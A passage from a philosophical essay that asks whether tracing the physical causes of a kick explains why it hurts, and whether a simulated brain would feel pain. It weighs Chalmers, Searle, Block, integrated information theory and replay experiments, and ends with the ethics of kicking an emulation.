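2. Her hurting helped to cause her words.
3. Her words have a sufficient physical cause.
4. Something with a sufficient cause does not also have a second, separate cause.

Any three of these can be true together, but not all four. Robb, in *Identity Theory*, gets the same conflict from three claims by stating closure more strongly, so that only physical properties can produce physical effects. Each of the main positions gives up something different:

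| Position | What it denies | What the pain does |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | That the hurting is non-physical | It is one of the steps in the trace |
| Epiphenomenalism | That the hurting helped to cause her words | Nothing |
| Interactionism | That her words have a sufficient physical cause | It changes what some neurons do |
| Overdetermination | That there is no second cause | It causes words that her neurons would have caused anyway |
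| Russellian monism | That the hurting is separate from the physical causes | It is part of what those causes are in themselves |

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2025) thinks this conflict makes the hard problem hard. *Language writ large* calls it the "apparent causal superfluousness of feeling". Harnad imagines a robot that talks and acts just like a person, and an omniscient deity who assures us that it feels. We would know that the robot feels, but not how or why. He adds that feeling *feels* causal. Ana, for example, would say that she limped because her shin hurt.

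Some physicalists conclude that there is nothing further to explain. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents their argument as an objection to its own position. In it, future neuroscientists measure the brain of someone looking at a rose and correctly predict that she will say she is experiencing its redness. But this prediction shows only that her words need no further cause. To conclude that no further feeling exists, we would also have to assume that anything real must help to cause behaviour.

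### Laws that link brains to feelings

Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism mechanically, so James Clerk Maxwell and others accepted electric charge and electromagnetic forces as basic. Chalmers proposes accepting experience as basic too. New basic laws, which he calls psychophysical, would specify which experiences accompany which physical processes. In his 1995 proposal these laws supplement physics without interfering with it, so every entry in the trace stays the same. The kick still leads to the words through neurons alone, and the laws add a feeling at certain points.

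One candidate is his principle of structural coherence, which links the structure of an experience to the structure of the information that the brain makes available for controlling behaviour. For example, the visual system analyses light along three axes, and the colours people experience vary in three ways: hue, saturation and intensity. If Ana's brain registers a fast signal from her shin and then a slow one, the principle implies that her pain has two phases. Investigators could also work out where she felt it and whether it was worse than a pinch, but not what the throb felt like, because that quality is not a matter of structure.

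Chalmers does not think this principle is basic, nor does he think so of a second one, that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. He suggests, as a basic law, that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. "Information" here means differences between physical states that can affect what happens further along a causal pathway. He calls the idea extremely speculative and leaves open whether all information has an experiential aspect. If it does, even a thermostat might have a very simple experience.

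*Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024) objects that laws of this kind leave experience without effects. If Ana's feelings cannot influence her brain, it is hard to see why she dwells on them or thinks they matter so much to her life.

### A feeling with no effects

Epiphenomenalists accept that feelings have no physical effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, the biologist T. H. Huxley compared them in 1874 to a steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the work of a locomotive. Huxley also described a frog that could still hop and swim after losing part of its brain, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He assumed the frog was unconscious and inferred that it did not need consciousness to move. This is weak evidence about Ana, because Huxley could not check his assumption and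 holding a grudge is much harder than hopping.

On this view, one neural state causes both Ana's throb and the changes in her brain that lead to resentment. If someone could remove the throb without changing the neural state, she would resent the man just as much. The throb is like a neuron that fires whenever she is resentful but has no influence on what she says.

Epiphenomenalism seems to get her resentment wrong, since she resents the man because he hurt her. But "because" can refer to her reason for resenting him or to what caused her resentment. The man caused her pain, so epiphenomenalists can agree that he wronged her and that she has a good reason to resent him. They have to deny that the pain itself moved her to resent him.

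Many people think this is absurd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this objection may have persuaded more people than any other. Chalmers answers with a point from David Hume. Ana has noticed only that complaints regularly follow pains, and she would have noticed the same regularity if a brain state caused both. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that epiphenomenalism contradicts the evidence, but it gives no reason to believe the view.

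The psychologist William James argued that feelings without effects could not have helped animals survive, so natural selection could not have favoured them. Chalmers replies that selection favours certain brains, and psychophysical laws then supply the feelings. That would explain why animals have feelings, though not why unpleasant ones accompany injuries. Supposing that feelings have effects does not by itself explain this pairing either. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the physicist Adrian Kent accepts James's argument but says he is still struggling even to sketch a model that would explain why consciousness seems so well adapted.

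Another objection comes from how scientists study experience. In a typical experiment, a volunteer presses a button to report whether she consciously saw a picture. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, argue that if her experience makes no difference to the button press, the result cannot support any theory of consciousness. *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice* goes further and calls causal closure unscientific.

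Epiphenomenalists can reply that a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm even though neither causes the other, because low air pressure causes both. Similarly, "It hurt" could be evidence of pain if one brain state causes both the pain and the words. But this assumes that Ana can know she is in pain, which Chalmers's paradox of phenomenal judgement puts in doubt. Philosophers still disagree about how serious this problem is, and Strøm-Hansen (2021) defends one epiphenomenalist reply in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*.

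On the overdetermination view, the pain does have an effect. If two marksmen hit a target at once and either shot would have knocked it over, both shots are causes. Perhaps Ana's pain and her neurons were likewise each enough to produce her words. But she would then have said the same thing without the pain, so this is only a small improvement on the view that the pain does nothing.

*Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) tries to give consciousness effects without adding any non-physical force. It relies on a popular theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first would be a way to change the second. The equations of physics do not specify which quantity is the cause in this sense. The equation for Ana's neurons relates voltage to current without specifying which one someone is controlling. The paper infers that closure cannot even be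 defined within this theory of causation. However, its model concerns the functional aspects of consciousness, and it becomes an ordinary physical model if one ignores the direction of control. The paper may show how a state of Ana's whole brain can cause her words, but it does not show how a feeling separate from that state could have any effect.

### A feeling that moves neurons

Interactionists deny causal closure. They think that the kick produced a feeling and that the feeling then changed what happened in Ana's brain. This contradicts the thought experiment's stipulation that only known physical laws govern her neurons. If interactionists are right, a simulation built on those laws will eventually stop matching the original.

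Even a tiny influence could do this. As an illustration, we can add a term E, in millivolts, to the integrate-and-fire rule to stand for the contribution of the pain:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{rest}) + R\,I + E$$

The neuron from the earlier example fires at −55 millivolts. If its inputs make R times I equal to 14.9 millivolts, its voltage levels off at −55.1 and it never fires. If the pain adds 0.2 millivolts, the neuron fires after about 100 milliseconds. That spike can set off others, so by the next day the living Ana might say something that her simulation does not.

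Running the simulation on a real machine would not let experience influence what the simulation does. Kleiner and Ludwig point out that engineers design and test processors to follow their specified computations exactly and to suppress deviations. If a feeling arose in the computer and affected its circuits, error correction would remove the effect.

Nobody has made the comparison that would test this prediction. Chalmers says that no experiment has revealed or ruled out such effects, though he admits there is little direct evidence that behaviour needs a non-physical cause. In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), the physicist Don Page says we have almost no direct evidence either way about whether known physics fully describes conscious beings. The indirect case against a departure from known physics is strong, since neurons consist of ordinary atoms and known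 physics describes such atoms very well elsewhere. But no one has measured every input to a neuron in a person's brain precisely enough to notice an unexplained 0.2 millivolts.

If the simulation did behave differently from the original, the team should first suspect that they had left out some ordinary physics. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (Sanfey, 2023) reviews evidence that neurons influence one another through electric fields as well as synapses. In the rabbit hippocampus, slow activity can spread without chemical signals between cells, and electric fields applied to brain slices can change when neurons fire. Johnjoe McFadden's theory identifies consciousness with information in such fields, which push neurons towards or away from firing. A simulation without these fields might therefore go wrong even though nothing non-physical was involved.

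Chalmers thinks interactionists' best option is to appeal to quantum mechanics. An unmeasured particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as two different positions. In the standard formulation, measuring the particle makes the superposition "collapse" into one state, and the theory gives the probability of each outcome. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement and whether collapse really happens. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen explore the idea that consciousness causes collapse. One law would determine when a physical system becomes conscious, and another would determine how its consciousness brings about collapse.

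They notice that the usual objections are somewhat circular. Many physicists reject this idea because it is dualist, while many philosophers reject dualism because they think physics leaves no room for it. Neither objection is a good reason to reject the two views together.

Even if Ana's pain causes a collapse, it may not have the right sort of influence. If outcomes in her brain follow the usual quantum probabilities, her pain does not favour resentment over forgiveness. A simulation that chose outcomes at random with the same probabilities would behave in nearly the same range of ways, so the team might never notice a difference. If the pain did favour resentment, the usual probabilities would be wrong inside her brain. Chalmers acknowledges this difficulty. Sanfey adds that quantum effects usually involve energies and times far too small to matter in warm, noisy brain tissue.

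Kent has significant but not overwhelming confidence that there are new laws connected with consciousness. He mentions a proposal to look for departures from quantum theory in a quantum computer. A departure would be remarkable, but we would learn little about Ana if we found none, because the computer might not have had any experiences.

In *Life and experience as irreducible dimensions of nature* (2026), the psychiatrist Fredric Schiffer more boldly proposes a "Force of Experience" as a possible fifth fundamental force. He cites the whole of human civilisation as evidence that it has effects. But we should expect the same civilisation if brains produce behaviour by ordinary physics alone. Schiffer says the force needs further physical specification. Until it has that, nobody can calculate where a simulation without it would go wrong.

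Even a confirmed gap in the physical account would leave the hurting unexplained. Chalmers notes that scientists who found such gaps might fill them with new entities, which he calls "psychons", and describe those entities by what they do. The team could add psychons to the simulation and trace the whole path from the kick to the resentment again, but someone could still ask why anything that behaves like a psychon should hurt.

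### Feeling as what matter is

Russellian monists accept causal closure and still give the pain a causal role. On their view, Ana's pain belongs to the inner nature of the physical events that the trace already contains, rather than being an extra event between the kick and the resentment. A simulation based on known physics would therefore still predict what she says.

In the panpsychist version, even particles have very simple experiences, while in the panprotopsychist version they have only properties from which experiences can arise. Both sound strange, but Chalmers sees no direct evidence against them, since everything would look the same to us if either were true. For the same reason, ordinary observation gives no direct evidence for them.

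The most serious difficulty is the combination problem. Ana feels one throb in one place, but her brain is made of a huge number of atoms. If those atoms have experiences, why don't the experiences stay separate? Bricks make a wall when laid in the right places, but nobody knows of an arrangement that would turn many small experiences into a single larger one. Panprotopsychists have a similar problem, because nobody knows how properties that are not experiences could add up to Ana's throb.

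Some philosophers hope to avoid this by saying that the pain is the inner nature of a whole neural state, not something built up from particles. Chalmers replies that if the particles already cause every effect, the pain of the whole state again causes nothing. If the whole state has causal powers of its own, physics is incomplete at the level of particles, and the view becomes a form of interactionism.

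Keppler and Shani (2020), in *Cosmopsychism and Consciousness Research*, propose that a field of consciousness fills the universe and identify it with the zero-point field, a background of electromagnetic activity. In their account, each way the field can oscillate carries an elementary quality of experience. When neurons fire in synchrony, the brain locks some of these oscillations together and so selects an experience. Ana's pain would arise when the activity that followed the kick became synchronised.

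Unlike particle panpsychism, Keppler and Shani's proposal does not require small experiences to combine, but it has to explain how one universal field becomes Ana's pain and not also the man's. They cite evidence that conscious perception goes with large-scale synchrony in the brain, though theories without a universal field can accommodate the same evidence. They also postulate the link between oscillations and qualities, so they do not explain why the oscillations that Ana's brain selects should hurt.

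### How much would a basic law explain?

Suppose that researchers had found a law linking a certain organisation of the brain, O, with throbbing pain. They could then explain Ana's pain like this:

1. Whenever a brain has organisation O, the person feels a throbbing pain.
2. The kick gave Ana's brain organisation O.
3. So the kick hurt.

Lewis's deduction looks similar, but he took its first premise from the meaning of "pain". Here researchers would have to learn the law from cases, as Broad thought people must learn which smell goes with ammonia. With a detailed enough law, they could predict how much a harder kick would hurt and whether a patient under an anaesthetic felt anything. An investigator who had never been in pain could make the same predictions, but she still would not know what a throb feels like.

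None of them could explain why O goes with pain instead of pleasure or nothing. Chalmers admits that a theory of this sort does not explain why there is experience at all, but he thinks this is no worse than physics not explaining why there is matter. Schiffer also says that researchers should recognise experience as basic and stop trying to derive it. But they would still need the laws to know which physical processes experience accompanies.

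The comparison with physics also works better for some laws than for others. A separate law for every kind of pain would amount to a list of correlations. A single law about O would explain more, but it would be a basic law that applied only to highly organised brains, and Chalmers finds it odd for an unexplained fact to appear only there. His law about information is simpler and applies much more widely, though it may imply that thermostats have experiences. If true, it would explain why Ana felt something when information about the damage to her shin reached the right parts of her brain. It would not explain why information has an experiential side at all, and if the law is basic, there is no deeper law that could explain this.

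## Would the simulated person feel the kick, and could anyone find out?

Whether the simulated Ana feels pain is a separate question from whether the trace explains pain. Chalmers thinks the trace leaves pain unexplained, but he argues that she would feel the kick.

### Replacing Ana's neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that two systems with the same functional organisation, in corresponding states, have the same experiences. A functional organisation consists of a set of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs. It does not specify what the parts are made of. It must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed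 enough for a brain.

He begins by supposing that the principle is false, so that a silicon copy of Ana could have her organisation but feel nothing. Surgeons could turn the living Ana into this copy one neuron at a time. They would replace the first neuron with a chip that receives the same signals and produces the same outputs. Then they would replace its neighbour and let the two chips communicate digitally, and so on through the whole brain. If the man kicked her at any stage, she would wince and later say, "It hurt, and I still resent him," because her organisation would not have changed.

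On this assumption, she feels the kick fully at the start and not at all at the end. If the pain disappears all at once, surgeons could turn it on and off by swapping a single neuron for a chip and back again, or even by swapping a few molecules inside the neuron. Chalmers says that no known basic law of nature contains a jump like this, and any place for the jump would be arbitrary.

The alternative is that the pain fades. Partway through, Ana would feel only the mildest twinge but say, and sincerely judge, that her shin was in agony. She would be awake, rational and paying attention, yet wrong about almost everything she felt. Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, and Ana's is not. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it. Chalmers concludes that the pain most likely does not fade either, so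 the silicon copy feels the kick.

The American philosopher John Searle imagined instead that the patient would notice the change. As chips replace his neurons, he goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. If Searle is right, Ana would be amazed to find her pain fading while she heard herself still complaining. Chalmers replies that nothing in her head would produce this amazement, since her remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the replaced neurons did. A new belief would require some difference in that activity, unless beliefs don't depend on the brain at all.

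This argument leaves open whether the copy feels something else, such as a tickle where Ana feels a throb. A gradual change from throb to tickle need not involve any mistakes, so Chalmers uses a second argument. We can compare Ana with no neurons replaced, with 10% replaced, with 20%, and so on. A throb and a tickle are so different that at least one of these ten steps must make a noticeable difference. The surgeons install the chips involved in that step beside Ana's own neurons as a backup circuit, with a switch. When they flip the switch, her throb becomes more like a tickle, and when they flip it back, the throb returns. Her experience "dances", yet she doesn't flinch or pause, and if asked, she says nothing has changed. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

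He admits that a difference too slight for anyone to notice could survive the argument, and so could a difference in something Ana was not attending to. But he thinks that anyone who accepts larger unnoticed changes has a bigger problem. The molecules in Ana's neurons change all the time without affecting what the neurons do, so if the material matters, her experiences may already be changing without her noticing.

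### Would Ana notice?

Both arguments assume that healthy people are generally right about what they feel. A critic can object that we should expect them to be wrong here. Ana's judgement about her pain is something her brain does, and the surgeons chose the chips to keep everything her brain does the same, so she would make the same judgement whether or not the pain faded. In ordinary cases, such as taking an aspirin, her pain and her brain's functioning change together. Her accuracy in those cases is no evidence about a case where only the pain changes.

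Chalmers doesn't need to treat her report as evidence. He can say that a world in which rational people's judgements don't match their experience is stranger than one in which they do, and that we should prefer the less strange hypothesis. This is a reasonable argument from simplicity, but he says himself that it is no proof and that opponents can accept fading if they also accept this mismatch. Someone who already has a reason to think that living tissue matters may be willing to accept both.

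Even if the arguments succeed, they show only that the organisation comes with pain under the laws that link physical processes to experience in our world. They start from the observed fact that people with brains like Ana's have experiences, but don't explain why. Chalmers calls this view nonreductive functionalism. So he can consistently say that the simulated Ana feels pain and that the trace doesn't explain why, much as a doctor can be sure that a drug will stop a headache without knowing how it works.

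### From a brain of chips to a program

The gradual replacement ends with a separate chip for every neuron. Ana's simulation might instead run on an ordinary computer, where far fewer processors update the neurons in turn and keep their states in memory. Chalmers extends his argument to such cases by imagining tiny people in place of the chips. They gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one person does all the work. He thinks the experiences survive if the causal organisation does, even among marks on paper. He should therefore believe Simone, the woman the LessWrong writer simulated with pencils, when she says she is conscious.

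Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, doubts that a computer simulating a brain shares the brain's organisation. He grants for the sake of argument that consciousness depends only on structure, not material. He shows how to pair each state of the computer with a state of the simulated brain so that the two sequences run in the same order. But this pairing matches only whole states, and does not make the computer's parts interact as neurons do. He adds that computers also simulate galaxies, and that it would be unreasonable to think a computer is conscious just because it is simulating a brain.

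A supporter of Chalmers could reply that the stored numbers for Ana's neurons depend on one another in the same pattern as the neurons do, and that the numbers in a galaxy simulation do not. The disagreement is then about whether numbers that depend on one another through a shared processor have the same organisation as the neurons. The replacement argument can also be applied here, since Ana would keep saying the same things while a shared processor replaced her chips. But the argument would again depend on her being right about what she feels.

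### A storm that wets nobody

Searle thought that people who expect a simulation to feel pain confuse simulating something with duplicating it. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and a simulated stomach cannot digest a pizza, an example that Gidon and colleagues quote. He held that brains produce consciousness through their biological causal powers, and that a program can describe those powers without having them. Dennett had made a similar point using the example of a simulated hurricane.

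Some simulations do produce what they simulate, however. A computer simulating a pocket calculator really does add 17 and 25 to get 42. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (Schilling and Krauss, 2026) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which squares on a grid are "alive". The same patterns emerge whether a computer or a person with pencil and paper applies the rules. Schilling and Krauss think consciousness is probably more like these patterns than like rain.

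Neither comparison settles the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether pain is like a sum or like rain. Anything with the right structure has the same sum or the same pattern on a grid, but a structure of numbers isn't rain, because rain has to be water. Schilling and Krauss accept that an unknown physical mechanism might be necessary, and that failing to find one does not prove that computation is enough. Their account requires a continuous loop between a mind, a body and an environment, but they think the body and environment could be virtual, as the simulated Ana's are. They also point out that people with artificial sensory implants and prosthetic limbs show no sign of disrupted experience, but this is weak evidence, since such devices mostly replace the brain's inputs and outputs rather than the brain itself.

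### A billion people with radios

In *The China Brain*, Ned Block (1978) tried to show that the right organisation is not enough for feeling by describing a system that has it and plainly seems to feel nothing. He starts with a body like a human one whose head is full of little men. Each has one small task. For instance, if a card on the wall shows the letter G and a certain light comes on, one of them presses a certain button and changes the card to M. Together they carry out a complete set of rules for producing a person's behaviour.

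Block then replaces the little men with the population of China, which was about a billion. The citizens communicate by two-way radio, satellites display the letters, and for one hour the whole nation controls an artificial body. If the rules describe Ana and somebody kicks the body, it winces and complains. Functionalists seem committed to saying that this system is in pain, in addition to whatever the citizens feel. Block thinks this is absurd unless functionalists can give an independent reason to believe it. He doesn't object that the nation would react slowly, because we can imagine intelligent beings so slow that we could talk to them only by using time-lapse films.

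One could reply that a lump of grey tissue doesn't look like something that could feel pain either. Block agrees, but says that we know from our own case that brains have experiences, and we don't know this about crowds. He adds that engineers designed the system to imitate a person, so the best explanation of its screams is the design, not pain.

This last point has less force against the simulated Ana, because the team copied the mechanism that makes a woman who does feel pain say "It hurt", rather than programming the simulation to say it. Her words are still no independent evidence of pain, since the copying would produce them whether or not she felt any. Chalmers offers the independent reason demanded. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with people who carry radios, and asks when the pain is supposed to fade. How much Block's example proves therefore depends on how good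 this replacement argument is.

### What the hardware does

Integrated information theory implies that Ana's simulation would feel next to nothing on an ordinary computer. Its supporters begin with features that they think every experience has, such as being unified, and work out what a physical system would need to have them. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2015) explain that Φ (phi) measures how much more a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states than its separate parts do. According to the theory, the higher a system's Φ, the more conscious it is. They use this to explain why people can lose most of the cerebellum, which holds about 80% of the brain's neurons, without complaining of any loss of consciousness. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so its Φ is low.

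To apply the theory to Ana's simulation, we would have to measure the computer, not the simulated neurons. Tononi and Koch compare the simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the machine. They suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny systems, each with a very low Φ, because each transistor connects to only a few others. A machine whose circuits acted on one another as neurons do might have a higher Φ. The same simulated Ana could then be in pain on one machine but not on the other, while saying the same thing on both.

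Tononi and Koch accept this separation of behaviour from experience. They point out that any network with feedback can be approximated, over a limited time, by a larger one in which signals travel only forwards. The two give the same outputs for the same inputs, but the larger network has no Φ. They call it a "perfect" zombie, though unlike Chalmers's zombies it duplicates only a person's behaviour. Their theory also has the strange result that a circuit made of one sensor and one memory element has a tiny amount of experience. That doesn't refute the theory, but its supporters can't then reject Block's nation simply because a conscious nation would be bizarre.

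### Playing the kick back

If it matters how neurons act on one another, it should make a difference to keep their activity and remove the interaction. Gidon and colleagues imagined doing this in 2022. A volunteer sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while instruments record every spike in her brain. The experimenters then turn off the light and play the recording back through electrodes that force each neuron to its recorded voltage. Every neuron fires just as before, and she presses the button again. The essay starts from the hypothesis that firing neurons cause experience, and asks at each of three steps whether she still sees green:

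| Step | What the experimenters do | What follows if she no longer sees green |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Make each neuron fire with an electrode, so that no neuron makes another fire | The same firing is not enough, and perhaps neurons have to cause one another's firing |
| Disconnection | Also block every synapse | Something at the synapses matters, even when it has no effect on the firing |
| Removal | Also cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and play its part of the recording into it | The position of the neurons matters |

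Anyone who says she sees green at every step should also accept that her experience would somehow continue after further cuts, even with her neurons scattered far apart. Gidon and colleagues say that several leading theories give no reason to reject the argument before this point. Under integrated information theory, she no longer sees green at the replay, because the electrodes override every interaction between neurons. Under theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, she no longer sees green at the removal, which changes the field.

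The same three researchers, Gidon, Aru and Larkum, later used a subtler version to challenge the view that consciousness comes from performing the right computation. In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), they simulated a "brain" of five neurons with two inputs. A green light turned on both inputs, and all five neurons fired. A red or blue light turned on only one input, and a single neuron fired. They recorded each neuron's voltage under green light, then attached a device to each neuron that compared its voltage with the recording and injected current only if the two differed. When they showed the network a red light, the devices injected the missing current, and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When they showed it a green light, the voltages matched the recording, so the devices injected no current and the neurons made one another fire exactly as they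 would have without the devices.

Yet the devices had changed the computation. What a system computes depends partly on how it would respond to other inputs, and with the devices switched on, the system would respond to every light as if the light were green. If experience comes from computation, switching on a device that does nothing can change or even remove an experience. The team could load such devices with the log of Ana's kick, restart her from the moment before it, and let the man kick her in the same way. Every event in her brain would happen as it did the first time. It is hard to believe that the kick would now hurt less.

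Functionalists can reply that a system's organisation includes what it would have done in other circumstances. They have a good reason to say this, because if only the actual sequence of states mattered, almost any object that changes over time, even a rock, could count as performing any computation, including Ana's. What would have happened also matters to facts about Ana's options. Whether she was free to leave the room depends on whether the door was locked, even if she never tried it. But her pain seems to depend on what was happening to her at the time.

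This is a serious difficulty for the view that computation alone produces experience, though it rests on an intuition, as Block's example does. The five-neuron simulation adds little to the argument, because it only confirms that the devices work as described. Integrated information theory has a similar consequence. According to Tononi and Koch, a silent neuron that could have fired contributes to experience, but one that a drug has disabled does not. Gidon, Aru and Larkum think this is less of a problem for that theory, which concerns what a system is rather than what it does.

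### Why asking her does not help

The team could run the simulation, kick Ana and ask her whether it hurt. She will say yes, just as Dynomight's robot would. Chalmers expects her to say it and to be right, and Searle would expect her to say it and be wrong. In terms of probability:

$$\frac{P(\text{feels} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{does not} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{feels})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{does not})} \times \frac{P(\text{feels})}{P(\text{does not})}$$

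If the simulation is accurate, she is certain to make the report whether or not she feels the kick, so the first fraction on the right is 1. Someone who thought beforehand that she had a 30% chance of feeling the kick should still think so after talking to her. Cleverer questions would not change this, because her organisation also determines her answers to them. If she said that she felt nothing, the team should conclude that the scan or the program was wrong. Interactionists might expect a different answer, but they reject the set-up.

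A volunteer with Chalmers's switch in her head would be no better able to find out. Chalmers says there is no point in doing the experiment, because we already know she would report no change.

### What tests on people can add

Researchers can learn more from people, whose experience comes and goes and who can often report on it afterwards. In one method that Tononi and Koch describe, doctors send a magnetic pulse into the cortex, record the electrical response from the scalp, and measure how much they can compress the recording. A widespread and varied response is hard to compress and gets a high score. The score drops in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and by 2015 it had been high in every conscious person tested.

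If the team ran the same test on the simulated Ana, a simulated pulse would spread through her cortex just as a real one spreads through the original Ana's, and she would score just as high. Yet integrated information theory, which inspired the measure, implies that she feels almost nothing if she runs on an ordinary computer. So a test that works well on people can't be used on a simulation until we know whether the same activity is a sign of consciousness there too.

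Another approach is to find out which theory is right about people and then apply it to Ana. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a direct test of integrated information theory against global workspace theory, which developed from Baars's idea about broadcasting. Supporters of both theories agreed on the design and stated their predictions in advance. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and measured their brain activity with scanners or with electrodes inside the skull. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would represent what people saw, with a burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished.

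Each theory got something right and something important wrong. Activity at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the picture was shown, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony there. Frontal areas carried some information about what people were seeing, but not all the details that workspace theory required. The researchers also mostly did not find the burst of activity there when the picture vanished.

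A clear win for either side would have been relevant to Ana, but not decisive. Workspace theory is about what a brain does with information, so it suggests that an accurate simulation would be conscious, while integrated information theory suggests that it would not. But all 256 people tested had brains made of the same material, so someone could accept everything that integrated information theory predicts about the cortex and still reject what it implies about computers. Tononi and Koch hope to test their theory on people and then extend it to harder cases, which is sensible. They also suggest that a person could connect an artificial circuit to her own brain to see whether her experience changes. However, if the circuit did exactly what neurons do, she would report no change, whether or not her experience had changed.

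### How the two answers combine

Whether the simulated Ana feels pain and whether explaining the mechanism explains pain are separate questions, so philosophers and scientists can combine their answers in four ways. For those who think the simulated Ana feels nothing, the second column is about the living Ana's trace.

| Does the simulated Ana feel the kick? | Does the trace explain why a kick hurts? | Who holds this |
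|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Dennett, broadly, and other functionalists who think that pain is whatever plays the right role |
| Yes | No | Chalmers |
| No | Yes | Searle, provided that the trace includes the biology by which brains produce pain |
| No | No | Tononi and Koch, at least for ordinary computers |

Searle is in the third row because he thought biologists could in principle explain how brains cause consciousness. Tononi and Koch are in the last row because they think the problem of explaining experience by starting from the brain may be "almost impossible to solve". They start from experience instead. Illusionists belong in the first row only if "feel" means being in a state with the effects of pain.

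### Would it be wrong to kick her?

The team has to decide whether to kick the simulated Ana without knowing whether she will feel it. To find out what causes her resentment, they will have to restart her many times and kick her in most of the runs. Anders Sandberg, in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), recommends assuming that an emulation may have any mental property the original had, and treating it accordingly. He also suggests that researchers could block the output of its pain systems. This works only if they know which systems suffering depends on, and it would remove what Ana's team wants to study. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue that only living, self-maintaining bodies can have experiences, so switching off an AI that begs to stay on harms nobody. If they are right, kicking the simulated Ana does not hurt her. But a team that was 90% sure of this would still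 be taking a one-in-ten chance of hurting her each time they kicked her.
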